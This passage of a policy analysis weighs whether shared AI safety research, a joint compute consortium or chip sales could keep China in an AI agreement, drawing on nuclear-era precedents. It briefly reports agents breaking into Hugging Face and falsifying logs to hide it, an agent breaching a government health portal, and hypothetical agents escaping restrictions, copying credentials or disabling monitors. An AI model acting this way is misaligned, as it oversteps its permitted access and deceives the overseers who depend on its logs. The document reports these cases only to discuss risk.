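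More complex safety work required much closer contact. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American weapons laboratories began to work directly with their Russian counterparts on guarding bomb material, keeping records that would reveal a theft, and warhead safety. Scientists visited one another's closed sites. The United States paid for much of this because it feared that Russian material might reach terrorists or hostile states. The work lasted about 20 years. By 2014 Russia could afford to guard its sites itself. At the end of that year, after it had annexed Crimea and Western governments had imposed sanctions, it told the United States that it would stop most of the joint work at those sites.

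Ding's study also covers failed cooperation with China. American and Chinese weapons laboratories held smaller exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended around the time a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

Ding's findings suggest that a simple safety technique would be a poor inducement to stay in an AI agreement, because a provider can't take back an idea it has explained. A complex one, such as a permissive action link for AI that blocked unauthorised use of a model, might work better because the recipient would keep needing the provider's help. But that help would require trust, and the United States and China trust each other very little. The recipient might also end the joint work, as Russia did once it needed the help less and had other reasons to break with the provider.

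### Why a provider would struggle to withhold safety findings

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that AI safety matters to the United States wherever the AI is built, and that China builds some of the most advanced systems. An accident with a Chinese system could spread across borders and also harm the AI industry elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by scientists from several countries, warns that a few prominent incidents anywhere could create enough unease to deprive everyone of a technology's benefits. It concludes that even competitors should share some safety information.

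The United States benefits when Chinese AI systems are safer, so it has a good reason to share safety findings with China even if China leaves the agreement. Suppose the findings are worth 10 a year to China, in the invented units used for the participation condition. The United States gains 8 a year because Chinese systems become safer, and loses 3 because they also become slightly more capable. Sharing therefore leaves it 5 a year better off.

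If China left and resumed an unrestrained programme, its systems would be more dangerous, so the American gain from making them safer might rise to 14. The harm to the United States from sharing the findings might double to 6, because the two countries would be racing. The United States would then lose 8 a year by withholding the findings, compared with 5 before. If the Chinese government understood this, it would expect to keep receiving them after it left. The findings would add 10 to the value of leaving as well as to the value of staying, so they would not make China less tempted to leave.

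A threat to withhold a safety finding is believable only if sharing it would hurt the provider more than help it. An alignment method that greatly improved Chinese models might meet this condition, but a provider should hesitate to share such a method. For much safety research, the findings that a provider could most credibly withhold are also the easiest to convert into better models.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) deals with this problem by separating safety findings from the inducement to join. It proposes an international Safety Project with exceptional compute and access to advanced models. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, and its members would jointly own other, commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Those inventions would have to be good enough to give a state with its own AI industry a reason to join, and the provider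 would again have to worry about conversion.

A provider might still withhold safety findings for a while to bring China back. In the example, the United States would lose 8 by withholding them for a year, much less than the 45 a year it would gain from renewed Chinese restraint in the earlier illustration. But withholding findings worth 10 to China would bring it back only if other benefits already supplied most of the 35 it would need to stay.

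Governments also don't always act on their interest in a rival's safety. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped working together even though both countries would have suffered from a nuclear accident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An administration that thinks this way might cut off safety research with little regret. That makes the threat to end the research more credible, but the threat helps an agreement only if the provider reserves it for breaches. The laboratory exchanges ended in a dispute about spying, and China could not have saved them by following rules on nuclear safety.

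Talks on safety can still be useful even though the threat is weak. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes current contacts as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of an accidental crisis, and notes that they do not restrain AI development or include any enforcement. Rivals can benefit from such measures without an AI agreement, so they are a poor reward for staying in one.

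### What a state could not get from outside

Defenders of joint research can reply that members would receive more than published findings. A paper gives the result of a safety test, but researchers who run the test together also learn which approaches failed and how to set up the equipment. Staff who spend a year at a foreign institute learn things that nobody writes down. If Ding is right that complex safety technology requires close cooperation, a state outside the agreement could not easily learn it from publications.

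Some of this contact already exists without an agreement, though. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes dense personal networks among AI governance researchers and proposes moving some of them into government. A provider would therefore have to offer members something beyond ordinary academic work, such as tests on unreleased models, or restrict contacts that researchers already have.

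Two incidents in 2026 make early warning a stronger candidate. VOA reports that in July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Neither target was Chinese, but agents that can break into an Australian government portal might also get into a Chinese one.

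Suppose an American agent escaped its restrictions and entered a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American computers and could not quickly tell whether it was an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not deliberate. A quick message could identify the agent, describe what its developer had asked it to do and state whether the developer had stopped it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the incident channel agreed in September would probably cover incidents such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

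Even this warning would be difficult to withhold. If China had left the agreement, an American government would have at least as much reason to explain the intrusion, since China could retaliate if it heard nothing. Reserving emergency messages for members would put the provider itself in danger.

The provider could more easily withhold reports of incidents that never reached China. An American developer might discover during testing that an agent had copied its own credentials or disabled a monitor. Chinese developers would learn from a full report what to look for in their own agents. The report would also describe weaknesses in the American developer's defences, so the United States would have good reason to stop sending such reports to a state that had left the agreement. A report would do little to make Chinese models more capable, unlike an alignment method. It is therefore one of the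 few safety benefits that a provider could credibly withhold and that, while shared, would not help the recipient much towards conversion.

It is unclear whether anybody could supply these reports. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. China's government has more power over companies, but many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the officials with authority are separate from the people who know how to test models. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments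 would first need domestic reporting rules and then a common threshold for notifying each other.

The provider would also lose something by ending the exchange. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who argue that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of this insight makes an American government more willing to start joint research and less willing to end it. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to send scientists who know little, much as it gives states a reason to resist arms inspections.

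### Whether safer systems would reach use sooner

Better safety methods might let a company or an army deploy a powerful system it had held back because the system behaved unpredictably, and a rival would then face a stronger competitor. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* counts wider deployment among the purposes of its Safety Project, and Bucknall and colleagues list this effect among the risks they identify.

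Safer systems can cause more accidents in total if people use them much more. Suppose a Chinese firm uses agents for a million tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 leads to an unauthorised action, or 1,000 a year. If a shared monitoring method cuts the rate to one in 10,000, the firm may trust the agents with 50 million tasks, leading to 5,000 unauthorised actions. The method reduces the total only if use grows less than tenfold. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, a modest safety advance can raise the overall risk.

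Locks on nuclear weapons raise the same issue. A government that fears unauthorised use may store its warheads apart from its missiles. If it trusts its locks, it may keep the two together and ready to launch, and a rival could reasonably prefer that they stay apart.

This worry is most serious when nothing limits the recipient's systems. If an AI agreement caps how capable a model may be, better safety lets members make more use of permitted models but does not let them build stronger ones. The provider would still face more competition from Chinese companies and perhaps from the Chinese army, but the ability to compete is part of what the recipient would get in return for restraint. Unauthorised actions by AI agents also do harm in other countries, which the provider can reduce by sharing tools for stopping agents along with tools that encourage their use. The benefits of safety research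 justify sharing it, provided that partners begin with verification, standards and incident reports rather than the latest alignment methods.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint project might prompt the leading laboratories to do less safety research of their own and might spread technology with dangerous uses. It recommends careful limits on membership, strong information security, and joint appointments for safety researchers from those laboratories. Limits on membership would also help give states a reason to stay, because a state that left would lose its place.

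### Applying the five tests to safety research

If a state left the agreement, a provider could withhold places on joint projects, tests on unreleased models and detailed reports of the provider's own incidents. The state could still read published findings, and it would be unwise to withhold emergency warnings from it. So the state would still receive most of the cooperation that attracts the most agreement among rivals.

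Shared research gives members a continuing reason to stay, because new models fail in new ways and last year's reports lose much of their value. Results that partners publish together also remain useful to the provider, so it is less likely to tire of the arrangement than of a yearly cash payment.

These benefits become easier for China to replicate as its own research grows. The research group Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. China cannot reproduce an American company's incident records, but its developers' models are only a few months behind, so they would probably run into many of the same failures soon afterwards.

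There is little danger that a state would use shared verification tools, standards or most incident reports to make its AI more capable. The danger is much greater with alignment methods and techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, so a sensible provider would share less of these, and the total benefit would shrink.

China would have good reason to expect emergency warnings, because the United States has its own reasons to send them. But it would have less reason to count on the other promised benefits, given how the laboratory exchanges ended and how little either government can require its companies to disclose. Rules requiring developers to report incidents would make the promise more credible.

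In the invented figures, access to American models was worth 21 a year to a China four months behind, which was 14 short of the 35 it needed to stay. If the whole safety exchange were worth 20 to China, but China would lose only a quarter of that by leaving, the exchange would add 5 and leave a gap of 9.

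## Would a shared compute consortium keep such a state in?

A compute consortium might make up the remaining 9 in the invented figures, because China would own part of the facilities and of the models trained there, instead of needing another country's permission to use them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that developing frontier AI collectively could give states a reason to accept a governance regime, but calls the idea speculative. Governments have not yet run a frontier AI project together. The closest precedents are two consortia that European states formed in the 1970s to enrich uranium.

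### Four designs for a joint project

The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. The proposals for joint development differ mainly in how much trust in a rival they would require.

Such a project is best known as "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources in a similar way (The Next Web, 2024). *Building CERN for AI*, by the Belgian think tank Centre for Future Generations, develops this idea into a plan for a European institution that would build trustworthy AI.

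Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition, but usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. It would first try to make models of existing ability provably safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan and describes a closed site with an isolated network and security clearances. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a similar proposal, which would give a joint laboratory all training between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and ban anything larger.

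The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. Governments and companies would buy shares, and a developer such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do the work under contract. Members would need approval for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP.

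Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get access that reflects their contributions.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EU, member countries and companies, €30–35 billion over three years | Member states | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | The United States, its allies and companies |
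| Who hosts | A secure central site, with partner laboratories across Europe | A neutral country, such as Singapore | The United States (half) and other founders (half) | The United States |
| Who votes | Member governments, partly by investment | Member states, under a treaty | Governments by shareholding, with 52 percent for the United States | The United States decides and consults the others |
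| Who may use the output | Anyone at first, then licensed firms or users of a hosted service as models become more dangerous | All signatories | Members, with restricted access for other states that stop frontier training | Partner countries, through an API or licensed local operators |
| Are rivals admitted? | Not at the start, when members would be European states and Canada | Yes, and the United States and China could lead it | China could buy shares but would not be a founder | No |

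Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor have all included geopolitical rivals, but he argues that their work had few military uses, while frontier AI is a strategic asset that a partner could steal. Neither his partnership nor a European CERN for AI would offer China anything. A consortium could be an inducement only if it were closer to MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI.

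### What a 23 percent share would buy

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, which had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment.

Suppose a consortium built a facility twice as large, at $55 billion a gigawatt, and China bought all the shares left for non-founding members. Forethought would set these at 23 percent of the total.

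| | Whole facility | China's 23 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $110 billion | $25.3 billion |
| Power capacity | 2 gigawatts | 0.46 gigawatts |
| Yearly electricity, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1.2 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Compute, at Belfield's ratio of a million H100 chips per gigawatt | 2 million H100s | 460,000 H100s |

China could use its share all year or take the whole facility for 84 days. This would be a large benefit at present, because China's share, 460,000 H100s, equals a little over half of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. It would become less valuable as China made more chips. Forethought also lists the right to buy frontier chips as a benefit of membership, but a state with enough chips of its own would not need that.

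Pooling would still let China take part in a training run 4.3 times larger than its own contribution could support. Belfield thinks the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, or a little over threefold a year. On that trend, the joint run would be about 15 months ahead of what China could do alone with the same money.

But China could spend more. The $110 billion is about 15 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. China could afford it if it had the chips. Pooling matters more to smaller economies. If Europe spent the whole €30–35 billion on data centres, it would get about two-thirds of a gigawatt, less than Colossus 2 already has.

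Members would also share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific advances, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more state. Under Forethought's rules, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. But states that stopped frontier training without joining would also get a share of the profits, restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Joining would give China little more than a larger share of the profits and a vote.

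That vote would give China little influence. The United States could win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and the other founders would together hold 67 percent of the votes, so they could outvote China on major decisions too.

Seeing the other members' work may be worth more to China than the compute. Belfield points out that partners in a joint project must tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and what data it will use. This would make it harder for the United States to hide a run. China could not replace this information by making more chips, and it would probably lose it by leaving. Belfield would share some of it with adversaries outside the project to reassure them. In an AI agreement, the United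 States could make such reports conditional on China's compliance without admitting China to the project. The reports would reassure China much less if American companies could still train frontier models outside the project.

### How Intelsat kept partners that could build their own satellites

In the 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but they realised they lacked the technology and accepted American control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes in Intelsat and could not fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members, which in practice required some European support. In exchange for accepting American control, members got satellite service, a return on their capital,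 free access to the technical data, and a promise to renegotiate.

The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and allowed members to set up regional satellite systems under certain conditions. Intelsat then competed with some of its own members' systems until it became a private company in 2001. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

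Intelsat kept its members partly by allowing them to build rival systems. An AI agreement could not easily do the same, because its purpose would be to limit national frontier programmes.

### URENCO and shared technology

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. They agreed to pool this work in URENCO, build enrichment plants together, and use the joint technology only for peaceful purposes. A committee of the three governments oversees secrecy, safeguards and exports, and its decisions must be unanimous. Britain and the Netherlands hosted the first plants, and a German one opened in 1985.

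Each partner could therefore stop the others from spreading the technology. For its 1975 sale to Brazil, West Germany had to offer a less proven enrichment method, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, because its partners would not release the centrifuge. URENCO also found a way to sell its centrifuges without sharing how to build them. The manufacturer installs them in France and New Mexico, and the operators there only run them.

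URENCO has about 30 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. It has held together for more than 50 years even though any of its three members could probably have enriched uranium alone. Each had contributed technology and would have lost future improvements by leaving. But the three were also military allies under American protection, and joint ownership made West German enrichment easier for its neighbours to accept. Britain kept its bombs and, until 1982, an older enrichment plant outside the venture. URENCO did not keep its designs entirely secret, since A. Q. Khan copied some of them.

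### Eurodif and Iran's share

France founded Eurodif, a uranium enrichment consortium, in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. France alone owned the technology and hosted the plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, while the other partners supplied money and bought fuel. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and the following year Iran took over the Swedish 10 percent stake through a joint company with France. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the enriched uranium. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards construction.

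The plant began production in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government cancelled the Shah's nuclear contracts, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. When it later revived the nuclear programme and asked for the uranium, France refused to supply it. The two governments argued for about a decade, until France agreed in 1991 to a settlement of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as a reason to enrich at home.

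Eurodif protected France well. It raised foreign money, gave away no enrichment technology, and left the French government free to withhold fuel. But Iran learned that its claim on a plant in another country depended on the host. Though France could reply that Iran had broken the contracts first, a Chinese government considering a share in an American data centre would probably care more that Iran never received the uranium.

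### Keeping the host from seizing the facility

Forethought's main protection against seizure is split hosting. Half the compute would be in the United States and half on other founders' territory, and every founder could switch off the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project, but they would do little for China, which would not be a founder and so would have no switch, no part of the weights and no data centre. Even a founder could only stop the work and could not recover its investment from a site in another country, and a host that planned a seizure would try to disable the switch first. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after all parties have approved it. These would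 give better protection if each side trusted them, but a state with its own chip industry could replace those on its territory.

If the founders let China host as much of the facility as it paid for, China would be safe from seizure, but it would also lose no equipment by leaving. If it hosted only $10 billion of its $25.3 billion share, the other members could keep the remaining $15.3 billion when it left. They could also keep that equipment even if China had broken no rule, which a government that remembered Eurodif would fear.

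Splitting the compute also reduces the advantage of pooling it. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when training was federated across separate machines. Engineers may narrow that gap, but the largest joint training runs would still be easiest at a single site in one member's territory.

### What departing staff could take with them

Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC's scientists work in separate compartments, sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and accept a ban on similar work after leaving. They point out that the United States kept the nature of its wartime bomb project secret even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, still passed information to the Soviet Union, as Belfield notes.

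Legal penalties would work even less well if the scientist's own government wanted the information. If China left the consortium, it could call its researchers home and probably wouldn't prosecute them for helping its national programme. Dividing the work into compartments would limit what each researcher knew, but it would also keep China from seeing the other members' work, and that access was one of its reasons to join.

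Hausenloy and colleagues see a related danger in the safety research. A method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could greatly strengthen a large one, so they would vet results before sharing them, even with member countries. They suggest that many states could join the ban on outside development while few took part in the most advanced research. This would protect the project better but give most members little more than a customer gets.

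### Keeping the weights inside the consortium

The strictest arrangement is sealed operation, in which members use the joint models but never hold them. The Centre for Future Generations proposes moving to this once models become too dangerous to license to companies. Belfield would also consider sending weights to licensed operators in each partner country. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations under inspection. But unlike fuel, which a reactor uses up, weights can be copied any number of times.

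Dividing the encrypted weights among members protects them in storage, but to run the model, the project has to reassemble them inside the chips, where the host has the best chance of stealing them. A host that controls the building and makes its own chips would be especially hard to stop. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected on a discussion forum that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could be reason enough not to build one. Sealed operation weakens that objection for weights kept at a neutral site or in the provider's territory, but it does not prevent distillation from the model's answers.

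### National programmes beside the joint one

A member could also take part in the consortium while running a competing programme at home, and would have good reason to do so if the consortium were slow. China has done this in fusion research. China, the United States and Russia are among the seven members of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France that is not due to start its main research until 2034. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers are building a smaller experimental reactor in Hefei, which they aim to complete several years earlier.

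Forethought would ban unapproved frontier training outside its project. Hausenloy and colleagues would do the same for theirs, enforcing the ban through cloud providers and, in the longer term, controls on the chip supply. Belfield would achieve something similar by selling the best chips to the partnership first. These measures would not constrain a state that made its own chips and ran its own data centres, so the other members would need to inspect them.

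A consortium could make inspection somewhat easier. Belfield argues that as investment in the joint project grows, a participant is less likely to be hiding another of the same size. But a smaller secret programme could still do damage if it could use what the state's scientists had learned in the joint one.

### Whether forfeiting a share would deter a departure

Defenders of a consortium can add a rule that a member loses its share if it leaves or cheats. The F-35 programme has tried something close to this. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a partner that also made parts for the aircraft, for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and received repeated warnings, but it still took the missiles. It continued work on its own fighter, which first flew in 2024.

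The financial loss to China would be small. Forfeiting the full $25.3 billion would be equivalent to losing about $2.5 billion a year at a discount factor of 0.9, or roughly 0.013 percent of a $20 trillion economy. The loss would also shrink as the chips aged. If AI made the project enormously profitable, China could lose far more in future profits, but it would also have more to gain from leaving with the technology.

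### How a consortium does on the five tests

If a state left, the other members could deny it future training runs, profits, votes, reports of joint work and any equipment outside its borders. They could not take back a site in its territory or what its staff had learned.

Members would keep benefiting only if they kept investing, since a facility that nobody upgraded would lose most of its appeal within about five years. Intelsat's members agreed to renegotiate their terms, and an AI consortium would probably need a similar promise, especially if China's share of the world's compute grew.

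If China made its own chips, it could replace the consortium's computing power, but not the other members' research or the advance warning of their training runs. The most serious weakness is that a project that let Chinese scientists do useful frontier research would also teach them how to continue it at home. China would find the promise of shared benefits most believable if it hosted part of the facility and could block major decisions, but those terms would also make it easiest for China to leave and hardest for the United States to agree.

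In the invented figures, whether the consortium would keep China in depends heavily on the project's technical lead. Suppose the joint models replaced access to American ones, and working on them gave China know-how worth a one-time 100 if it left. The benefit needed to keep China in would rise from 35 to 45. Joint models a year ahead of China's own would be worth 50 to it, which would be enough. Models only four months ahead would be worth 21, and the shortfall after adding 5 for safety research would rise from 9 to 19. A sealed project that taught China nothing would keep the shortfall at 9, and China's vote, its profits and its view of American work would have to be worth at least that much.

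## Would either government make the offer, and would the other believe it?

Neither government has offered the other any of these benefits in return for limits on AI. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Over the same period, Washington tightened its chip controls, and Beijing pressed its companies to do without American chips.

### What the talks of 2026 produced

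Trump and Xi agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports an interview that month in which Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side, said he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead. The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, as the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

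Later that month, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but neither includes a promise to share the benefits.

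Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be a modest form of joint safety research. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. He did not link the exchange to any limit on AI, so there would be no breach for either side to punish by ending it.

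Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

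That week, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*). But in his speech to the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two statements are consistent if he would accept light rules agreed directly with China but reject an international body with powers of its own. Most designs for an AI agreement rely on such a body to inspect members.

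UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, still described the round as scheduled and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the two sides met that day, and no outcome had been widely reported by early December.

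Analysts told VOA they did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation at all. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### The chip rule of 16 November and the offer of older chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on American chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting them. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of press reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met.

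The rule came out of a dispute inside the American government. Export controls are the Commerce Department's job, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent had complained in public that Commerce was too slow. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and on 4 December the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

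Washington still allows some sales. Bessent called Nvidia's H200 the ceiling for China and expected no change, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). But that same week Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200's whole family of chips to China, even though the Commerce Department had licensed sales to certain customers. Bessent blamed a shortage of Chinese orders. So the seller and the buyers ended a benefit that the government had permitted.

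Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This is the closest an American president has come to promising China a future benefit in AI hardware, but it would be a weak inducement. The fastest Blackwell chip, the B300, dates from 2025, so it would be three to four years old by then. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by about the same margin, so China would be buying roughly what Huawei could already design. The offer would still be worth something if Huawei could not make enough chips. But Trump asked for no restraint in return, and he leaves office in January 2029, so his successor would probably have to decide whether to allow the sales.

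### What China proposes to share

Under China's proposals for sharing AI, China would mainly provide it to developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. A Chinese action plan published at the same time called for shared computing infrastructure, open-source models and training for poorer states. The foreign ministry describes its dialogue with Washington as a pathway towards AI "for good and for all" and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

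These proposals don't ask recipients to limit their AI programmes, so they would do little to hold an AI agreement together. Much of what China shares also consists of open-weight models, which a provider cannot withdraw. But the proposals show which position Beijing would find acceptable. If China joined as a supplier of models and training to the other members, it would lose that status by leaving, and it would not have to admit that it depended on anyone. Washington would need to accept a Chinese-led body as part of the arrangement, which is unlikely while it sees the two countries as competing to supply the rest of the world.

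Export controls on AI tools capable of hacking offer a second, narrower opening. A News reports that Beijing has proposed such controls on Chinese tools. American officials complain about attacks that use Chinese models, so they already want this restraint. If both governments kept such tools from outsiders, each would benefit without handing over any technology.

### Washington's reasons to refuse

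The simplest American objection is that a bargain could make the United States lose its lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting, and Frudd also quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this will see limits on its own companies as the biggest drawback of an agreement, on top of anything it pays for benefits to China.

It will also put a low value on China's restraint. In the earlier illustration, a provider that valued that restraint at 45 a year could offer at most 35, just enough for a state with its own chips. If Washington expected to win the race anyway and valued Chinese restraint at only 30, it could offer no more than 20, and no bargain would be possible. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar. An official who holds that view has little reason to offer benefits for what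 denial still achieves without them, and by the time he changed his mind, China would be asking for more.

A second objection is that shared benefits could help China's armed forces. Chinese policy encourages civilian technology companies to work for the military, and a general-purpose model that helps an engineer design a pump will also help design a missile part. This is a strong argument against sharing the best models or training scientists together, but a much weaker one against sharing incident reports and verification methods.

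American officials also doubt Chinese promises. In 2015 Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would use hacking to steal commercial secrets for its companies. Such hacking declined for a time, but by 2018 US officials said China had broken the agreement. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Any president who proposed sharing AI with China would have to answer questions about both the hacking and the smuggling.

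### Beijing's reasons to refuse

Chinese leaders worry that a supplier who can cut them off eventually will. The suspension of foreigners' access to two American models in June 2026 supported that view, and so did a chip rule that took effect on the day of a friendly summit. Chinese companies are preparing for a cutoff. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and A News reports that DeepSeek is using Huawei's.

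Beijing would also ask what it had to accept in return for the benefits. Bessent's remark that there would be no talks if China led implies that the United States wants rules that suit whichever state is ahead. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that an agreement would fix China in second place. The negotiator would expect better terms once China could make enough chips, so delay has some appeal.

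But delay has drawbacks too, since the new restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Chinese companies want American chips and models, which suggests that the government knows these benefits are valuable but objects to depending on them. If so, a more reliable promise might do more to change Beijing's answer than a larger benefit with no guarantee.

Such a promise would have two weaknesses on the American side. A new president can reverse it, as Trump did with Obama's Iran deal. And private companies own the models, so the president would be promising something the government does not own. Four measures might help.

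### A reserve that a third party holds

The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. The agency's board approved the project in 2010, donors gave $150 million, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. A third of the money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett, and most of the rest from the United States, the European Union and several other governments.

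A state can buy from the bank if its supply has failed for exceptional reasons and it cannot find fuel on the market or from another government. The state must have safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA must have no unresolved doubts about its compliance. The agency's director general applies these criteria, so the original supplier has no veto. The buyer pays the market price, so the agency can refill the bank. No state is known to have drawn on the bank, and it is hard to name one that gave up enrichment because of it. Several developing countries feared that the bank would become an argument for taking away their right to enrich.

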